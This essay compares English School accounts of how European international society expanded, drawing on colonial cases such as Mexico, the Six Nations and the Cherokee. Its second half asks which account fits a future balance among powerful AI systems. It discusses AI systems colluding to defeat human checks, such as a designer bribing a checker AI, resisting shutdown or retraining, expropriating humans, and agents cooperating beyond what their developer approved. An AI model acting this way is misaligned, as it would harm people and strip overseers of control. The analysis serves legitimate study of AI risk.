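Tim Dunne and Christian Reus-Smit edited *The Globalization of International Society* (2017) as a successor to Bull and Watson's volume. They credit the earlier editors with seeing that a worldwide order of sovereign states was something new. But they think that encounters between Europeans and others influenced international society from the start, and that it always belonged to wider networks of trade, migration and belief. They also abandon Bull's distinction between an international system and an international society. In their chapters, Phillips argues that contacts across Asia, Africa and Europe helped form European international society before Europeans expanded overseas, and Jennifer Welsh focuses less on who joined and when than on how different polities fitted into a global order at different times.

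Burles (2023), in *Globalizing the international*, objects that Dunne and Reus-Smit keep more of the old account than they realize. Bull compared order to a row of books on a shelf and disorder to a heap on the floor. On Burles's reading, the world's political orders were a heap until the late nineteenth century, when the spread of the European states system first made them parts of a whole. Bull asked how that happened. Burles argues that Dunne and Reus-Smit assume what they set out to explain, because they explain it by a global order that already existed. They also project a recent European arrangement back over several centuries, which makes it look permanent. Burles finds the same fault in Keene's proposal to study stratification, because polities can hold higher and lower positions only within a system that includes them all.

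The objection works well against Welsh, who writes of a global order throughout, and much less well against Phillips. Merchants carried goods and diseases between China and Italy in the fourteenth century, but the two places did not belong to one political order, and nobody in Mexico took part in these exchanges. A historian can therefore use early contact to explain a later system without assuming that the system already existed. Dunne and Reus-Smit make this kind of explanation harder for themselves by dropping Bull's distinction between contact and shared rules.

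Burles also quotes Zarakol's warning against reading a known ending into earlier events. Bull is less guilty of this than his reputation suggests. He thought the states system had been the exception in world history, and he ended *The Anarchical Society* by considering what might replace it.

### Agency and conquest

English School writers have mostly conceded that the older history made non-Europeans look too passive. Costa Buranelli and Taeuber, who belong to the school, agree that this history usually shows peripheral peoples trying to join international society and seldom shaping it. They also say that the school still needs to confront the violence and dispossession with which international society began. These two demands can conflict, because a history full of bargaining and local initiative may make conquest look like a joint enterprise.

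In *Navigating Beyond the Eurofetishist Frontier of Critical IR Theory*, Hobson and Sajed (2017) say that critics of the West often portray non-Western people either as silent victims or as heroic rebels who change nothing, which leaves all effective action to the West. They want to study everything in between, including the small evasions of daily life, while recognizing that people usually acted within limits set by Western power. The nationalist movements that ended colonial rule, which they cite, are a good example of effective non-Western action. Their claim about daily life is harder to test because, as they admit, nobody can predict the cumulative effect of such acts.

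The conquest of Mexico shows that people can influence how something happens without controlling where it leads. The people of Tlaxcala, a rival of the Aztecs, supplied most of the army with which Hernán Cortés took the Aztec capital in 1521. They had their own reasons, and they later obtained privileges from the Spanish crown. Without them, Cortés would probably have lost. But Spain ruled Mexico for the next three centuries, and most of the indigenous population died within the first of them, chiefly of disease. The agency of rulers is also different from that of the people they ruled. The kings of Whydah, for example, bargained skilfully with Europeans, partly over captives.

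Indigenous peoples who now live in states founded by settlers are the hardest case for every version of this history. Pearcey (2016) argues in *The Exclusions of Civilization* that European empires excluded these peoples from international society by bringing them under domestic law. Once that happened, a people no longer had a place in international law, and nobody abroad had to ask whether it belonged to international society. Pearcey finds Bull and Watson more nuanced than most readers allow and wants to keep their account as one part of a larger, connected history, but he thinks it covers the European side of that history much more fully than the other.

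The Six Nations of the Grand River, in Ontario, tested this boundary. Their ancestors had fought as allies of the British crown, which settled them there in 1784, and their council considered itself the government of an independent people. In 1923 its speaker, Deskaheh, went to Geneva to ask the League of Nations to hear the council's dispute with Canada. The Dutch government forwarded his petition, and Ireland, Estonia, Panama and Persia later asked that the Assembly receive it. Britain objected that this was a domestic matter of the British Empire, and the request went no further. In the autumn of 1924 the Canadian government replaced the hereditary council with an elected one under Canadian law.

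Deskaheh understood the rules of international society and found four member states to support him. This was agency by any reasonable definition, but it did not change the outcome. A history that described his diplomacy but not its failure would be as misleading as one that left him out.

Pearcey's phrase "exclusion by inclusion" best describes the period after settlers had become strong enough to enforce their law. In much of North America, Native nations remained outside effective colonial control long after Europeans claimed their land. The Comanche dominated the southern plains well into the nineteenth century, and Congress did not end treaty-making with Native nations until 1871.

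Decolonization did little to change the exclusion of indigenous peoples from international society. On 15 December 1960, a day after Resolution 1514 had given all peoples a right to self-determination, the UN General Assembly adopted a test for recognizing colonies that applied to territories geographically separate from the country that ruled them. Belgium had argued in the 1950s that the UN's concern for colonized peoples should extend to indigenous peoples within independent states. It wanted to deflect criticism of its rule in the Congo, but the argument was sound, and many governments with indigenous populations had an obvious interest in rejecting it. In 2007 the Assembly recognized indigenous peoples' right to self-determination by 144 votes to 4, with Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voting against. The declaration does not permit the break-up of existing states,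 so indigenous peoples now have rights in international law without the option of joining international society as states.

### The four premises again

The expansion thesis, as Little reconstructed it, ends with decolonization making membership of international society universal. Nearly all overseas colonies did become members, but peoples like the Six Nations did not. Bull and Watson could reply that they were writing about states, but European settlers and their governments had largely determined which peoples would get a state.

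The premise that a distinctive society formed in Europe is defensible if "distinctive" refers to the combination of resident embassies, a deliberate balance of power and, eventually, legal equality. But Europeans did not work these things out only among themselves. The Ottomans were heavily involved in European politics, and Spain was governing Mexico a century before the Peace of Westphalia.

European trade and conquest did connect the Americas to the other continents, and in the nineteenth century they produced the first political system that covered the world. But merchants had linked the shores of the Indian Ocean long before Vasco da Gama arrived in 1498, and he crossed from East Africa to India with a local pilot.

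The account's weakest premise is that non-European states joined international society by accepting its rules and satisfying its existing members. Japan and Siam come close to fitting it. China and Persia, however, had dealt with Europeans under treaties before anyone asked them to qualify for membership, and the East India Company acted as a sovereign without seeking admission. Most of today's members became independent after 1945, when governments no longer judged whether new states were civilized.

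## Which account fits a balance among AI systems

Some writers on artificial intelligence hope that several powerful AI systems would keep one another in check, much as Bull thought the balance of power kept any one state from conquering the rest. They mean future systems that pursue their own goals over long periods and outdo people at most kinds of work. If a few such systems existed, each stronger than any human government but none able to dominate the others, they might well agree on rules for living together. It is less clear whether these rules would protect humans or only the systems themselves. The dispute over the expansion thesis bears on this question because European states restrained one another for centuries while they ruled other peoples.

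Most comparisons of AI with colonialism do not address a balance among AI systems. Axios' *AI is ushering in a new era of colonialism* (2026) reports the charge that companies take data from marginalized groups much as empires took land. In that comparison, the companies are the colonial power and AI is their instrument. E-International Relations' *The Silicon Conquistadors* comes closer, likening AI's arrival to the landing of the conquistadors and warning that humans may become a subjugated species. People who discuss AI risk online have pointed out that Europeans fought one another constantly and still divided up other continents. None of these writers draws on Bull, Watson or their critics, so the predictions below apply that debate to a case its participants did not discuss.

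### What each account predicts

On either account, the AI systems that already recognized one another would decide who else had full rights. If the expansion thesis is right, they would probably apply a test humans could pass, such as whether they keep agreements and have governments able to enforce them. The critics would expect the test to suit the AI systems that set it, and to change when humans came close to passing. For example, AI systems might reasonably require one another to open their code to inspection, but no person could meet that requirement.

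The two accounts differ most over the rules for outsiders. In Bull's terms, humans and AI systems might at first form an international system but not a society. The rules AI systems followed among themselves would cover humans once humans joined their society. Under the dual-order thesis, humans would live under rules from the start, but different ones from those among AI systems. AI systems that never interfered with one another's data centres might take over a human government's courts or budget, leave it its other powers, and justify this by saying they ran these things better. Anghie would add that they might describe their standards as universal, although only humans were likely to fall short of them.

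Bull thought that rivalry helps outsiders when the powers are deeply divided but harms them when the powers share a framework for competing. The critics would expect the powers to settle their quarrels by sacrificing the outsiders' interests, as Britain and France did after Fashoda. Chatham House's *Why AI must be decolonized to fulfill its true potential* (2023), an article about AI as a tool of human domination, goes further, arguing that competition between the imperial powers helped to maintain colonialism.

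Under the expansion thesis, humans would gain entry by adopting the members' rules and convincing the members that the change was real. The critics argue that outsiders mostly got in when they had become too costly to rule or the members had weakened, and often on unequal terms. Suzuki's work suggests the further danger that a human government that won recognition might learn to treat other humans as the members treated outsiders.

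### One law for everyone

In *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson gives an early argument that humans could be safe among much stronger machines. He thinks people should judge future robots as they would judge a foreign country to retire to. They would not care much whether its people shared their values, but they would want it to protect their property. We can work and trade with robots while they are about as able as we are, but once they are far more capable, we will have little to sell and will live on what we own. He argues that we could do so safely if the robots used the same law to keep the peace among themselves as they used with us.

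Hanson's whole argument depends on that condition, and colonial history shows that it can fail. The British government respected French sovereignty during the decades when its officials ran Mysore, and there is little sign that British rule there made anyone in Paris fear for French property.

*The case for AI property rights*, an essay last revised in January 2026, gives one reason the law might stay the same for everyone. Its author asks why the rest of the United States does not seize Alaska, whose wealth he puts at roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution and would easily win a war. His main answer is that everyone else would then wonder whose property was next and stop working and investing. AI systems that owned property would face the same problem if they expropriated humans. This argument works even if nobody wants to buy human labour, because it depends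 on the systems' trust in one another.

The author recognizes that AI systems could settle on a different rule, under which only AIs have secure property. He thinks history makes this less likely than people suppose. Conquerors seldom took everything, and some Indian royal houses kept their lands until 1948. The United States harmed itself when it expelled the Cherokees in the 1830s, because other Native nations stopped trusting its offers. He considers Tasmania the most plausible case in which taking everything served the conquerors' interests, and says that Tasmania had no authorities with whom Europeans could negotiate.

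The Cherokee case supports the critics more than he allows. The Cherokees had treaties, a written constitution and, in 1832, a Supreme Court ruling that Georgia's laws had no force in their territory. Georgia still gave out their land by lottery that year, and in 1838 the army drove them west. The lottery winners kept their farms, and white Americans went on buying and selling land with confidence. A society can evidently expropriate outsiders without alarming its own members if everyone knows who the outsiders are. The claim about Tasmania is also doubtful. In the early 1830s George Augustus Robinson, acting for the colonial government, persuaded most of the surviving Aboriginal groups to leave their country. In 1846 some of the exiles petitioned Queen Victoria, saying that they had given up their country by agreement.

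The essay's most useful suggestion, which its author offers as a guess, is that expropriation is likelier if a powerful and sharply separate society of AIs suddenly meets human society than if many kinds of AI develop gradually inside organizations that also employ people. In the second case, it would be harder to draw a line between members and outsiders. But gradual integration does not rule out expropriation. The East India Company traded in India under Mughal grants for well over a century before it conquered Bengal.

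The number of AI systems matters too. According to *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), human property can survive meaningfully only if many independent agents trade peacefully under existing governments and laws. The essay distinguishes an "AI-oligopoly", in which a few systems compete in a fairly stable balance, from a "fully diluted" world of almost countless AIs. Hanson's argument suits the diluted world better, because millions of small traders would find it hard to agree on whom to exclude, whereas the fourteen governments that met in Berlin could do so in a few months.

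### Rivals who watch one another

David Brin, a physicist and science-fiction writer, relies on competition more than on a common law. In WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, he argues that soon only AI systems will be quick enough to catch other AIs cheating, so people should set them against one another. Each system would need a separate identity, tied to particular hardware, and roughly the same strength as its rivals. It would earn rewards, such as more memory or processing power, for exposing misconduct. People and other AIs would refuse to do business with any system that could not prove its identity. He admits he does not know whether this would work. Brin (2026), in *The future is not determined by AI's capabilities*, still calls reciprocal competition the only method that ever tamed human predators, citing lawyers and businesses as examples.

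The comparison with lawyers leaves out the judge. Opposing lawyers expose each other's tricks because a court that neither controls will decide the case. A balance among AI systems also needs somebody to decide what counts as misconduct and hand out the rewards. If humans can no longer do this, the systems will have good reason to report offences against one another, but much less reason to report offences against humans.

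Colonial rivals sometimes exposed one another's abuses. King Leopold II of Belgium ran the Congo as his private possession, and his agents took hostages and killed and mutilated people to make villages collect rubber. In 1904 the British government published a report on these abuses by its consul, Roger Casement. The report and a public campaign helped force Leopold to hand the territory to the Belgian state in 1908, and the worst violence declined. The Congolese had no say in the transfer. Britain also objected much less to similar abuses in the neighbouring French Congo, because it wanted France's friendship. Brin's method can therefore help outsiders, but only as far as the rivals' other interests allow.

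### Trade and the cost of war

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein start from a conflict between humans and AI systems, not a balance among the systems. The law currently treats an AI system as its company's property, so the company may switch it off or retrain it if their goals differ. A capable system would have reason to resist, and people would then have more reason to destroy it. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace.

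Salib and Goldstein's remedy is to give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue. Nobody could enforce a contract in which humans and AI systems promised not to destroy each other, because no court would survive the breach. But courts could enforce ordinary bargains, such as computing power in exchange for a cancer cure. Both sides gain from each bargain and can keep trading, so the value of future trade comes to exceed what either could win by attacking. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that peace is still not certain. A side that expects an attack should still attack first, so each has to be confident that the other prefers to trade.

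They also calculate what each side can expect from war. If war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest, each can expect 40 per cent from fighting. Both would prefer any settlement that gives each of them more than that. The calculation is less comforting when one side is much stronger. If the AI systems would win nine times out of ten, they can expect 72 per cent from war and humans only 8 per cent. A settlement that left humans with 9 per cent would then be better for both sides than fighting, and China signed the Treaty of Nanjing for much the same reason.

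Salib and Goldstein think trade could remain valuable even if AI systems became better than people at every task. A system would gain by leaving people the tasks at which its own advantage is smallest and using its time and energy for more valuable work. This principle, which economists call comparative advantage, shows that both sides can benefit from trade, but not that the stronger side would rather trade than use force. The Dutch, for example, valued Banda's nutmeg and Javanese labour but took both by force.

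Salib and Goldstein say that the incentives fail for some systems. War would not deter an AI that could defeat humans with trivial losses, and an AI with no better use for its time would gain nothing from trade. An AI might also be short of something that people need to stay alive, such as energy. In episode 44 of Daniel Filan's podcast (2025), Salib agreed that the model does not apply to a system with nothing to fear from humans. Salib and Goldstein add that the incentives might also fail if AI systems could easily coordinate with many copies of themselves, so they would not give AIs a right to reproduce. This exception matters a great deal for a balance among several systems, because if the systems coordinated, humans might face all of them together.

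Realists think law does little to restrain states under anarchy. In a brief discussion of international relations, Salib and Goldstein reply that AI companies, judges and police officers do not live in anarchy and mostly do what the law requires. That reply is fair while human courts can enforce their judgments, but a few AI systems stronger than any government would be much closer to the anarchy that realists describe.

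### Agreement among the strong

Eliezer Yudkowsky reaches the opposite conclusion in *AGI Ruin* (2022). Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of AI. He expects that in a world with humanity and twenty superintelligences with different goals, "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity". He argues that the superintelligences could make reliable agreements by reasoning about one another's code, and that humans could not take part because they cannot reason reliably about such code.

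Yudkowsky thinks this also defeats plans to play AI systems off against each other. If people asked one system to design a machine and another to check the design for dangers, the designer could commit to sharing the gains with the checker. The checker could verify that commitment and then approve a dangerous design. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, argue in their later book that losing control is the default result of building superhuman AI, so the danger he sees does not depend on several systems working together.

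*The case for AI property rights* contains a good reply to the claim about code. Even fully rational parties fail to reach agreements, because each has information it cannot safely reveal and neither can bind itself for the future. Nobody can yet read a neural network's intentions from its parameters, and there is no strong reason to think another neural network could do so perfectly. Two systems might build a third to enforce their agreement, but either could hide a flaw in it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), working for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI's agents had cooperated in ways the company had not approved, but these agents belonged to one developer and were not rival powers.

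Even if these doubts about perfect cooperation are right, humans are not much better off, because the strong can exclude the weak with far less cooperation. British and French ministers did not trust each other after Fashoda, but they still reached an agreement. Yudkowsky assumes a more demanding kind of cooperation than his conclusion requires.

He is less convincing when he infers that a party unable to verify agreements must be left out of them. Belgium could not have enforced the neutrality that the great powers guaranteed in 1839, but they respected it for 75 years, largely because none of them wanted a rival to control the country. An agreement among strong powers can protect a weaker party if each power has its own reason to keep it.

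The property-rights essay also asks why a conflict would set AIs against humans, when there could just as well be several coalitions that each include both. The question is reasonable, but mixed coalitions don't rule out conquest by one group. The armies that conquered Mexico and India for Europeans included both Europeans and local people.

### Two powers and an outsider

In an invented example, two AI powers each have a strength of 10, and humans hold resources that would add 4 to the strength of whoever takes them. If one power takes everything, it leads by 14 to 10, so the other has reason to resist. If each takes half, both stand at 12, so the split is consistent with a balance of power. The three powers that partitioned Poland reasoned in much the same way.

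Humans can still make the split unprofitable. Each power gains 2 from it, so each loses by taking part if human resistance costs it more than 2. Resistance that hurts only one of them may not be enough. If it costs the first power 3 and the second nothing, an even split would leave them at 9 and 12, and the first power would refuse. But if the first power took 3.5 and the second 0.5, both would end at 10.5, which is more than they started with. When the powers can adjust their shares, humans are safe only if the total cost of taking their resources is more than 4.

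*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a response to Hanson's claims about law, sets out a similar comparison for a single owner. At first glance, taking a person's property pays if its value, minus the cost of stealing it, is greater than the value of anything the person might produce with it. For two powers that split the resources evenly, the comparison has three parts. Let *c* be what human resistance costs each power, *g* what each would have gained by trading with humans instead, and *t* what each loses because the other now trusts it less. The split pays only if

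*c* + *g* + *t* < 2.

Salib and Goldstein in effect argue that *c* and *g* would be large, while *The case for AI property rights* is mostly about *t*. Brin would add a penalty for any power that its rival denounced, but two powers that have agreed to share the proceeds have no reason to denounce each other.

The colonial cases suggest that *t* was usually small. What European states did overseas did not make them distrust one another unless one of them took more than the others thought fair. Trade gave them some reason for restraint, but they could often keep its benefits by forcing people to work. The losses they suffered from resistance made the clearest difference, as when Ethiopia defeated Italy in 1896.

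Humans might also offer their resources to one power as its ally. The alliance would lead by 14 to 10, and the ally might prefer that lead to owning another 2 itself. It would have this preference only if it cared more about getting ahead of its rival than about its own holdings, which is one way to understand Bull's claim that deep divisions help the weak. The rival would then have a reason to resist the alliance, and humans could be caught in the middle of a war.

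Division can have another disadvantage for the two powers if it leaves them with a shared frontier. This helped Siam, which lay between British Burma and French Indochina. In 1893 French gunboats forced Siam to give up its territory east of the Mekong. In 1896 Britain and France each promised to keep troops out of the Chao Phraya valley, the heart of the country, because both preferred a buffer there to a shared frontier. They did not consult the Siamese, and they took more of Siam's outlying land over the next thirteen years, but Siam remained independent.

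### Members, outsiders and builders

The critics' account describes a balance among AI systems better than the expansion thesis does. A balance gives each power a reason to stop the others from taking everything, but no reason to leave anything to an outsider. The critics are also right that members can, for a long time, keep good rules among themselves and apply very different ones to everyone else. The inclusion arguments do not refute this, because each relies on something added to the balance, such as a shared law or profitable trade. They are stronger as advice about what to build than as predictions, and Hanson himself presents good law as something people should work to create and preserve.

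His advice is worth considering because humans, unlike colonized peoples, build the AI systems and now hold legal authority over them. The Bandanese did not design the Dutch East India Company and could not have rewritten its charter. For now, humans set the terms of membership, and AI systems are the outsiders. Salib and Goldstein would admit them with the right to own property, but would require them to disclose information to regulators and would limit how much they could improve their own abilities. The colonial comparison applies to humans only if they lose their authority over these systems or keep it in name only, as the Mughal emperor did in Bengal.
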